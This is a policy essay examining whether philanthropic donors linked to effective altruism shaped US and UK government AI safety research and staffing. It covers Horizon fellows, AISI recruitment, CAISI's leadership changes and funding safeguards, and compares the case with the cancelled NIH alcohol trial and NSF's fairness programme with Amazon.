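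Tracing the origins of AI Forge would require drafts of the Action Plan, any advice outsiders gave on it, and the names and past funders of the people at the January workshop. If the recommendation on AI control first appeared in a paper from an organisation that Coefficient funds, the donors were very probably responsible for it. If it came from DARPA staff who had worked on the earlier programmes, they probably were not. The list of winning projects will also show whether the money goes to people the donors trained or to DARPA's usual contractors and professors.

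DARPA has promised to update the challenges every six months, so the next version is due around December 2026, after the administration began its campaign against effective altruists. If the challenges on untrustworthy agents are still there, the subject probably no longer depends on its original funders. If they are gone but the work on deliberate attacks remains, the part of the agenda closest to the donors' concerns also had the weakest support in government.

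## Did governments need experts whom the donors paid for?

Donors can influence a research agenda by funding staff as well as by making gifts, and Open Philanthropy did both. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of AI specialists in Congress, federal departments and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Critics thought that a private faction had got inside the government. Defenders answered that the government had too few experts of its own. Their answer is easier to check than most claims in this dispute, because it depends on how many experts governments had and whether they could have found others.

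### Horizon's fellows

The specialists were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that, according to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". That year Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a non-profit may pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or a federal agency, so the host office gets a specialist without paying the salary.

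By the autumn of 2023 the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most involved in AI rules.

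Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy. Publishing who pays for each fellow would easily address Skaggs's concern. Stretton's rule is much stricter, and few specialist fellowships could meet it, since organisations seldom pay to place experts on subjects they do not care about.

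Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said the programme had no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, mentioned people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks among the applicants it would consider. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Sharing the donor's concerns therefore probably helped candidates at the start, but does not seem to have been required.

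Zwetsloot also said that Horizon had become independent of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had already received an initial $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The 2023 money alone was more than twice the $5 million that NSF's research programme received from the same Moskovitz–Tuna fortune. Horizon told the newspaper that its many donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum".

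The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This spread makes it hard to accuse Horizon of favouring a party, but it does not show that the fellows disagree about AI, because concern about advanced AI crosses party lines. An unnamed source close to Horizon said the fellows' views varied widely. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, which is better evidence of varied views.

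Two fellows had worked on export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon replied that the host office decides what a fellow does. This defence is reasonable, but staff in an office with one AI specialist may find it hard to tell when they are relying too much on that person's judgement.

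Fox News made a broader charge in September 2025 against Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. It quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official as saying that Matheny had deliberately placed people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and with its contractors. A speech Matheny gave to effective altruists in 2017, when he worked at the intelligence agencies' research arm, is better evidence of his intentions. He told them that government positions were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could "wield incredible influence".

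RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and believed that sound policy needed a wide range of views. RAND also said that it did not see AI mainly as an existential threat. Its own researcher, the sociologist Marek Posard, had told VentureBeat in January 2024 that the movement's beliefs were not "particularly helpful" to AI policy, so the organisation at least tolerated dissent. Urging sympathisers to apply for government jobs is not improper, and environmentalists and free-market economists do it too. People who win those jobs in open competition draw a public salary and answer to their managers. Horizon's fellows also answer to the offices where they work, but a donor chose to make their posts possible.

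### One researcher in a department of 1,500

Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown largely because Washington lacked staff with technical knowledge. Britain has published better numbers on this shortage than the United States. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which later became AISI, wrote in its first progress report that the science and technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants when the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

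The Taskforce then hired quickly, and measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years to 50 within 11 weeks, and the Taskforce reported 150 in its second report, at the end of October. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

These figures are good evidence of a shortage, but Hogarth chose a measure that made it look as large as possible. Neither a statistician who had spent 20 years testing medical software nor an expert on discrimination in hiring would have added to the total. The measure also favoured applicants from the leading AI companies and the small non-profits that study their models, since few other people had worked at the frontier.

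Some of the first researchers came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research. The second report also named Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who specialised in evaluating AI's social harms. The Taskforce therefore recruited heavily from the donors' circle, but at least as heavily from companies and universities.

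The Taskforce also used public money. Its funding was £100 million, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, and its spending appeared in the department's ordinary accounts. Private donors helped in small ways; JueYan Zhang, for example, paid for a doctoral student to take a temporary role in AISI's parent department. But the Taskforce's two reports describe nothing like Horizon, where a foundation paid for a whole group of advisers.

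Its partners were similarly mixed. It had 11 by the end of October 2023, and by a rough count five had close links to the AI safety community or large grants from Open Philanthropy: ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and RAND. The other six included a cybersecurity company, a biosecurity consultancy and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders joined on secondment to develop tests of social effects. Jeff Alstott, one of the main contacts at RAND, was also circulating a plan for AI licensing in Washington. Dan Hendrycks, who had announced NSF's call to other safety researchers, led the team from the Center for AI Safety.

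Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board with Yoshua Bengio, senior national security officials and a family doctor. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The department did not answer when the newspaper asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest, and it may well have applied them, but readers could not check.

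Whether the shortage forced Britain to rely on this circle depends partly on how much time it had. The government had scheduled an AI safety summit for 1 November, eight weeks after the first report, and wanted to present its own research there. With two years to recruit, it could have trained computer scientists from elsewhere in government or waited for more university researchers to become free, but with only a few months it had to hire people who already knew the models. Even then, under a rule against hiring anyone from a donor-backed organisation, the Taskforce could still have recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oxford and Cambridge. That rule would have lost it some good people and made it rely more on former employees of the companies whose products it was about to test.

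### The planned award to RAND

In the United States, the shortage led to a different objection, about how an agency chose its outside help. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, set up the US AI Safety Institute. Three days after the order, NIST told staff of the House science committee that it planned to award AI safety research grants to two outside groups. It had not announced a competition or published a notice inviting others to apply, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The committee grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session in November or a briefing in December.

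On 14 December the committee's leaders, three Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to NIST's director, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They included Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, who have both since supported a larger budget for the institute. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that the letter said findings in AI safety research were often self-referential, the field lacked rigorous critique and its members disagreed about its scope and definitions. Academic critics of the donors make similar complaints, but these came from legislators who wanted the research done properly.

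The letter did not name either group. Politico identified one as RAND, citing an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review. In a later version of the article, RAND's spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresentation. According to AIPressRoom, NIST said only that it would reply "through the appropriate channels". But five days after the letter, it publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models.

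That spring, Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, so a grant from NIST would have added public money to an organisation the donors had already built up. A shortage of experts was a poor reason to avoid a competition, even though NIST could reasonably say that few other groups had studied whether language models help people to make biological weapons. A public notice would have taken a few weeks and shown whether any other group was qualified.

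### Paul Christiano's appointment

In 2024 the US institute appointed Christiano as its head of AI safety. That March, press reports citing anonymous sources said that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Anonymous reports are weak evidence of how many staff shared this fear. Others objected openly. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated the appointment as part of effective altruism's wider influence, and reproduced a social media post saying that Christiano saw a 50% chance of doom once AI reached human level.

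Christiano's case is hard because he had both the expertise and the ties. Very few people in 2024 had led a team that trained language models to follow human instructions, and he had done it at the company whose models the institute most needed to understand. A manager who ruled him out for his beliefs would have lost much of that knowledge. But NIST's work is measurement, and someone who expects catastrophe may choose to measure different things from someone who does not. An agency can reduce this risk by having people with other views design some of the tests, and by publishing its methods so that outsiders can see what it left out.

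He kept the job under an administration hostile to his movement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, described him as still head of AI safety at the unit, by then called CAISI. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, added that many people considered CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. Officials who dismissed others for their associations presumably thought he would be hard to replace, or had not paid attention to him.

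### CAISI without a leader

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign days into the job, and that some officials attributed this to its feud with Anthropic. Transformer reported that he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff when the department chose somebody else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction.

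His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The White House had meanwhile told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. By November 2026 the unit, renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

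The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer had reported that AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding, but it counted about $15 million for CAISI because it included half of a two-year $10 million loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with two sets of new models in 2026 listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI.

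CAISI's budget had been the same for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit people who could test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte thought the unit would eventually need about $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the present budget would pay for 25 people and Obernolte's for 250.

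The shortage at CAISSI was therefore real in 2026, but the government had caused much of it. Congress kept the budget flat, and the White House turned away Burns, a qualified director. Nobody has shown that donors paid for him, and his link to their circle was through his employer. The case suggests that a government that refuses to hire from companies and movements it dislikes will have trouble finding anyone with direct experience of frontier models.

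### Other places to find experts

Governments had at least three alternatives to fellows whom a foundation paid for.

| Source of experts | Who pays | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows funded by a foundation | A donor, through a non-profit | Horizon's fellows in Congress | The donor has views on the policy |
| University staff on loan | Government, the university or both | Yarin Gal, who kept his Oxford post | Often part-time; some laboratories depend on donors or companies |
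| Fellows funded by companies | Technology companies, through a scientific society | AI fellows in Senate offices | The companies sell the products under discussion |
| Direct hiring | Government | AISI's technical researchers | Expensive, and companies can outbid it |

American agencies have long borrowed university staff. Michael Littman, who headed NSF's main AI division when it published the 2023 call, was on loan from Brown University. A professor on loan can return to a secure job, and so has less reason to please a donor or a future employer in industry. Borrowing professors works well for running a grants programme, which is close to their usual work, but less well for testing the newest models, because in 2023 most of the people who had trained such models were in companies. It also does not completely avoid donors, who fund university laboratories too, as Good Ventures did at Santa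 Cruz.

Levine and Zwetsloot defended Horizon by pointing to other bodies that pay for technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for the association's AI fellows in the Senate. By Stretton's test, this arrangement is at least as bad as Horizon's, because the companies stood to gain or lose money from the laws in question, whereas Horizon's donor was acting on beliefs.

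Direct hiring is the cleanest arrangement but the most expensive. The Taskforce admitted that "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", and said its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join. It still hired more than 30 researchers in under a year. Kratsios similarly spoke of recruiting talented people for "tours of duty". Britain's success suggests that governments need not match industry salaries if the work is interesting and researchers get access to the best models.

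The first Horizon fellows cost nearly $3 million, a small sum by government standards and a fifth of what NSF probably put into Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Congress sets its own budget and could have paid for the same number of specialists, chosen by its own committees. It apparently did not think the matter urgent, so the donors filled the gap. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally government offices would have permanent experts of their own and fellowships like his would no longer be necessary.

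Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, disputed that there was a gap in government expertise. He told VentureBeat that many of the officials responsible for protecting the country had worked on AI for years before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that the department had set a policy on responsible AI and invested heavily in AI safety. At the time Beall ran a company that sold AI training and testing to the government, so he had a reason to stress that officials knew what they were buying. But DARPA's programmes support his claim that the government had people who understood how to make machine-learning systems reliable. The shortage was of people who understood the language models that companies had begun to sell. Britain had almost none, and the size of the shortage in the United States is unknown.

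### Advice on regulation and the choice of research

Most of the documented work by the donors' experts in Washington concerned regulation. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final and the grants had no effect on its recommendations. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House science committee. The Washington Examiner's examples are about chips, and Senator Blumenthal was writing a licensing bill while the fellow worked for him.

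Very little connects these fellows with NSF's call. Open Philanthropy set aside money for the first fellows in 2022, when its year of talks with NSF had probably already begun, and neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner listed NSF among the host agencies. The closest link is a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, but that job was far removed from writing the scope of a research programme. An aide said the fellow worked mainly on policy connected with the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some provisions on AI research. The committee later hired the fellow full-time.

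The House science committee, which oversees both NSF and NIST, had a Horizon fellow in 2023. That December, its leaders signed a letter that called the findings of AI safety research self-referential and questioned a grant to RAND, so the fellow is unlikely to have won the committee over to the donors' view of the field. The fellow may have had no part in the letter, or may even have contributed to it, since Horizon says its fellows include sceptics.

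The executive order is stronger evidence of an effect on research. RAND told Fox News that Matheny had no role in drafting it, but that RAND researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked. The order led to the US institute, and within days NIST, the institute's parent agency, planned to fund outside safety research, apparently including RAND's. This doesn't show that RAND's researchers suggested the institute or the grant, but it does show how advice on policy can lead to money for research, and why NIST should have opened the grant to other groups.

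Christiano's position may matter more in the long run. The AI Action Plan named CAISI as a partner in what became AI Forge, so Christiano would be an obvious person for DARPA to consult about the programme's research on AI control. No published document shows that DARPA consulted him, and the agency had its own reasons for wanting the research.

In Britain the effect of hiring on research is much easier to see. Before most of the Taskforce's researchers arrived, the prime minister had told it to evaluate frontier risks, and the companies had agreed in June 2023 to give it early access to their models. The new staff therefore did not choose that mission, although the government's emphasis did change. It had first described the £100 million as a way to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI", and in September it renamed the Taskforce to stress risk. The new staff had more say over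 what the mission covered in practice. One of the four subjects they prepared for the November summit was societal harm, Chowdhury's speciality, and another was loss of human control, on which Apollo Research was advising.

The same is true of the Alignment Project. AISI's staff wrote its agenda and ran the selection stage that eliminated the most applicants. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, one of AISI's research directors, had proposed with Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI that people could supervise more capable AI systems by judging debates between them. The proposal drew on complexity theory, which is prominent in the project's agenda. Irving came to the British government from Google DeepMind on a public salary, so AISI's staff explain the project's choice of topics better than its donors do.

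## Which safeguards would make shared funding accountable?

AISI named many of the people who shaped the Alignment Project and published its procedures, whereas there is no public record of the year of talks before NSF's 2023 call. Existing rules on private money mostly cover the choice of projects, which comes later.

### The law on private gifts

NSF's statute is an exception, because it limits what a donor may ask for. Under the text on govinfo, NSF may accept donated money only if the donor gives it "without restriction", except that it must further one or more of the agency's general purposes. A donor may choose the subject only for a prize competition in basic research. Read literally, the clause rules out the matching gift in the earlier example, because telling an agency what to study is a restriction.

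It is unclear how Open Philanthropy's $5 million met this test. NSF may have settled on the programme first and then accepted formally unrestricted money that both sides knew would fund it. It may instead have read "general purposes" broadly or relied on a different legal power. If the money was formally unrestricted, Open Philanthropy would have had no legal claim had NSF changed the programme's subject, though it could have refused to give again.

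NSF sets many of the terms of its partnerships call by call. In both 2019 and 2023, it kept its partner out of the decision, but what the partners could see differed greatly.

British law also focuses on how research projects are selected. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 includes the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must have regard to this principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, though they may still set broad priorities. The duty does not directly cover AISI's grants, because AISI is part of a government department. Under Treasury guidance, public bodies should keep a register of gifts, but a register records who gave what and not the discussions before the gift.

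### The trial of moderate drinking

NIH, the medical research funder that Myers studied, also forbids its staff to ask private donors for gifts. A separate non-profit, the Foundation for the NIH, raises the money and is supposed to keep donors at a distance from the research. In 2018 NIH cancelled a $100 million trial after finding that staff at one of its institutes, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), had broken this rule.

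The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to settle the old question of whether light drinking protects against heart disease, by randomly assigning 7,800 people to one drink a day or none. Many studies had found less heart disease among light drinkers than among non-drinkers, but some counted former drinkers as abstainers, and more rigorous studies found less benefit or none.

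*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) traces how the industry became involved, using emails released by NIH. Two university researchers approached the drinks company Diageo in 2013. Diageo brought in trade associations, and a policy centre sponsored by the producers then gathered their questions. NIAAA officials acknowledged that the study was very unlikely to proceed without the industry's money, so they and the researchers had to convince the companies that the trial would serve their interests.

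The companies discussed 14 aspects of the design. They wanted to know whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it, and how the team would communicate any negative results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Years before anyone enrolled, one of the researchers told them that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

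These exchanges began before NIH invited applications to run the trial. Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, who won the award, had already answered the companies' questions about the trial's methods. An NIH working group concluded that his contacts with officials gave him "a competitive advantage not available to other applicants" (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*). Some NIAAA staff also hid key facts from colleagues. One official, who knew that soliciting a gift was forbidden, wrote, "We have to be very careful not to be seen as driving this process" (Carome, 2018, *Outrage of the Month*).

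Five alcohol producers pledged $67.7 million through the Foundation for the NIH, and NIAAA planned to add $20 million. Enrolment began on 5 February 2018. In March the *New York Times* described how officials had courted the industry, based on documents obtained under freedom of information law. NIH suspended enrolment in May, when 105 people had joined, and announced on 15 June that it would end the trial. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018) reported that $4 million of public money and $11.8 million of private money had been spent by then.

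The working group also criticised the science. Reviewers commissioned by NIH thought the trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly, and its main outcome measure left out heart failure. The trial therefore "could show benefits while missing harms". The investigators defended the design, telling Cardiology Today (2018) that three outside scientific panels and 10 review boards had approved the protocol. If the working group was right, those panels and boards missed the bias, perhaps because each panel judged a finished document without knowing who had commented on earlier versions.

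The safeguards on the money worked as intended. NIH concluded that the Foundation had acted properly and that NIAAA employees had broken the rules before the Foundation became involved. The failure came while officials were choosing the subject, too early for a rule about selection to prevent it. Selection then failed too, because the donors were paying for a single trial, so anyone who helped choose the question also helped choose the design and, in effect, the researcher. By contrast, NSF's 2023 call was broad enough for 11 different projects in its first round, so influence over the topic left most choices open.

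The donors' motives also differed. Brewers and distillers stood to profit from a particular answer, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna had no obvious stake in whether a method for keeping a power grid stable would work. The companies behind the Alignment Project are more like the brewers and distillers, although they back 60 projects and OpenAI joined after the call had closed. But the alcohol case depended on who had approached whom and what they had promised, and nobody outside the talks knows that about NSF's 2023 programme.

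### NSF, Amazon and fairness in AI

NSF kept its partner, Amazon, much further from selection in its earlier programme on fairness in AI. NSF and Amazon had each promised up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The first call, in 2019, offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. In 2021, NSF lowered the range to between $600,000 and $1 million, and Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness* reported 13 winners from the following round.

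NSF barred Amazon from taking part in or observing the review. Before the awards, the company could learn only totals about the proposals, such as how many had arrived and how many fell into each rating category. Amazon had more power after NSF chose the winners. It paid its share through its own agreements with them, and could ask for reports, calls and site visits.

| | Amazon, 2019 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, 2023 |
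|---|---|---|
| Observing the review | No | Yes |
| Reading proposals | No | Yes |
| Who pays the researchers | NSF and Amazon, separately | NSF |
| Progress reports | Amazon may require its own; it does not see NSF's | Partners receive NSF's |
| Rights to inventions | Free licence, which Amazon can pass on | None in the call |
| Partner's employees | May advise projects if researchers ask | Barred from any part in proposals |

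The legal scholar Yochai Benkler criticised the programme in *Nature* in May 2019, arguing that companies were gaining the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. NSF's defence was that Amazon would play no role in selecting proposals, a point it made twice in the call. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* added that framing questions around real data and systems would let companies apply the results quickly. Keeping Amazon out of selection answers a charge of favouritism, but Benkler objected to companies' influence over which questions are studied.

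The wording of the call gives his objection some support. NSF expected the projects to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which is also what a company selling such systems would want. A team that suspected some uses of face recognition could never be fair would have had to present its work as a contribution to acceptance. But NSF also invited proofs that certain definitions of fairness contradict one another, which have little commercial appeal. It could also cite a 2017 forum of the American National Academies and the Royal Society, and a 2018 computer scientists' workshop, as evidence that researchers had thought fairness in AI important before Amazon offered any money.

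To protect the winners' independence, NSF let Amazon's researchers advise on the work but not direct it, barred winners from giving the company confidential information, and required them to publish their results promptly, apart from a delay for patents. AISI made no such promise about publication. The NSF-Amazon programme was less open about money. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the agency's public list of awards gives only NSF's share of each project's funding.

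In both programmes, NSF could stop a donor from choosing which proposals to fund, and it excluded Amazon almost completely from that choice. But NSF also built its 2019 programme around a subject that its partner wanted studied, and rules about reviewers could not prevent that influence.

### Six remedies

The table shows which of the three complaints (unequal influence, lack of accountability and lack of openness) each of the six remedies addresses. The first cost column leaves out the risk that a donor will withdraw, which applies to nearly all the remedies.

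| Remedy | Complaint it meets | Main cost | NSF's 2023 programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the negotiation record | Openness; helps with accountability | Staff time; less frank talks | No | No |
| Open consultation on scope | Influence, in part; openness, in part | Months of delay | No; a webinar after the call | No sign of one before the launch |
| Funders with opposed views | Influence | Slow agreement, vaguer scope | No; one fortune | Many funders, with similar aims |
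| Pooled money without earmarks | Influence | Smaller gifts | One pot, but for one topic | Mostly separate agreements |
| Disclosure of staff funding | Openness | Some loss of privacy | Officers named, but no statement of outside funding | Advisers named, but not all their ties |
| Independent evaluation | Accountability | Money, and several years' wait | None known | None known |

Mitchell and colleagues urged NIH to publish every document on the alcohol trial. Mitchell and McCambridge later obtained 4,784 pages of emails for *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* (2023), which found 43 NIAAA staff dealing with 15 industry bodies on matters other than the trial. One official offered a Diageo representative the choice of a new title for an international report on harmful drinking, and asked, "Any thoughts?" An earlier release had appeared to show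 an NIAAA director assuring an executive that the institute would not fund more work by David Jernigan, who studies alcohol marketing. Publishing such records can reveal decisions like that, which a funding call cannot because it lists only what an agency wants to study.

The same official had nine phone calls with Diageo about the report, but the emails show only that the calls were arranged, not what was discussed. A log kept at the time would take less work and be more useful than a later search through thousands of pages. It could list who met, who proposed the subject and what each side asked to change in the draft. Anyone can already use freedom of information law to request NSF's correspondence with Open Philanthropy. In Britain, people can make similar requests to AISI's department, but the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public backer of the Alignment Project, is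 not covered by the Freedom of Information Act.

Consultation follows from Lechterman's view that donors who do a government's work should let the people affected take part. An agency would publish a draft scope, invite comments and explain what it had changed. In 2023, AI ethics researchers could have used this process to ask NSF why fairness was missing from the scope, and NSF would have had to give a reason. Coordinated replies like those planned in the 2022 campaign could distort the results, so officials would have to judge comments by their arguments rather than their number. Unlike other respondents, the donor could still withdraw its money if it disliked the revised scope.

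Adding funders is a safeguard only if they disagree. Five companies paid for the alcohol trial and 11 joined the talks about its design, but they all wanted the same result. The Alignment Project's sixteen backers are more varied, yet none is known for doubting that governments should concentrate on advanced AI. A stronger safeguard would be to bring a foundation from the Humanity AI coalition into the same funding call as Coefficient Giving. The two might agree only on a scope so vague that reviewers would set the priorities, or they might split the money into two programmes under one name. Either outcome would still reduce the influence of a single donor.

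The most direct way to address unequal influence is to pool donations without earmarks, so that donors add to the budget and the agency chooses the subject. NSF's statute seems to require something close to this. Pooled money can still be earmarked, as when the Foundation for the NIH combined the drinks companies' contributions but every dollar was for one trial. A donor who fears advanced AI has little reason to give without earmarks, since NSF could spend the money on other subjects. A compromise would be to let donors name a field as wide as AI research and leave the agency to choose topics within it.

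Disclosing who funds staff would have met Skaggs's complaint about Horizon, and the same rule could cover the people who write funding calls. An agency could list everyone who worked on a call, who paid them and where they had worked before. Past jobs matter because one of the trade association's representatives in the alcohol emails was a former senior NIAAA employee. Mitchell and colleagues also complained that a 2016 article making the case for the trial did not mention its authors' talks with the industry. Jernigan warned in Public Health Post that disclosure seldom disqualifies anyone from publishing and that some people who take industry money fail to disclose it. Disclosure lets readers judge advice for themselves but does not reduce the donor's influence.

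Reich wants foundations to be evaluated, and evaluation is the only one of the six remedies that deals mainly with accountability. Evaluators could apply Myers's comparison of winners and losers, and say whether the programme produced useful work. Spending 2% of NSF's $20 million on this would cost $400,000, half the maximum for one of its smaller awards. Making the evaluation independent would be harder. Carome objected that NIH's director had picked the members of the group that investigated the alcohol trial and made his own deputy its chair. A body outside the agency, such as an inspector general or the National Audit Office in Britain, would be less open to that objection. A damning report could punish a donor only by damaging its reputation, but it would give legislators a reason to question the officials who took the money.

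### Whether strict rules would drive donors away

Defenders of shared funding can reply that every safeguard makes a gift to government less attractive, and that donors can easily fund researchers directly instead. Open Philanthropy's gift to NSF equals about 3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety research in 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff can approve a grant within two weeks, while the NSF programme took a year of talks before anyone could apply. If agencies add a consultation and a published log, a donor may pay the same professors without NSF running a competition. The public would then lose the published summaries of results and its say over which projects deserve money.

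Donors' past behaviour gives this argument only modest support. Amazon accepted a much stricter exclusion from the review than Open Philanthropy did and stayed for several rounds, although the licence and the separate agreements may have compensated for the exclusion. In the alcohol case, the lack of safeguards drove a donor away. KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study Following Controversy* reports that the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew because the controversy over sponsorship threatened the study's credibility. Donors who want NSF's approval to make a subject respectable also have a reason to accept some delay and to want the process to look clean.

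Public money can sometimes replace a lost donor. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes a trial in Spain, now funded by the European Research Council, that will follow more than 10,000 regular drinkers for four years. It will compare giving up alcohol with drinking moderately, a question closely related to the American trial's. But the American trial had collapsed years earlier, and a government may never fund research on a subject it considers unimportant.

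How much it matters if donors leave depends on which complaint one takes most seriously. A private grant redirects no public money, so a critic worried about agenda capture might be glad to see donors fund research themselves. Someone who shares Lechterman's view that citizens should control protection from grave dangers could find private funding worse than an imperfect public programme, because voters would have even less say. That person should prefer rules that place little burden on donors. A log of meetings and a list of who paid the staff would require donors to give up only their secrecy, and would take an agency a few days' work.
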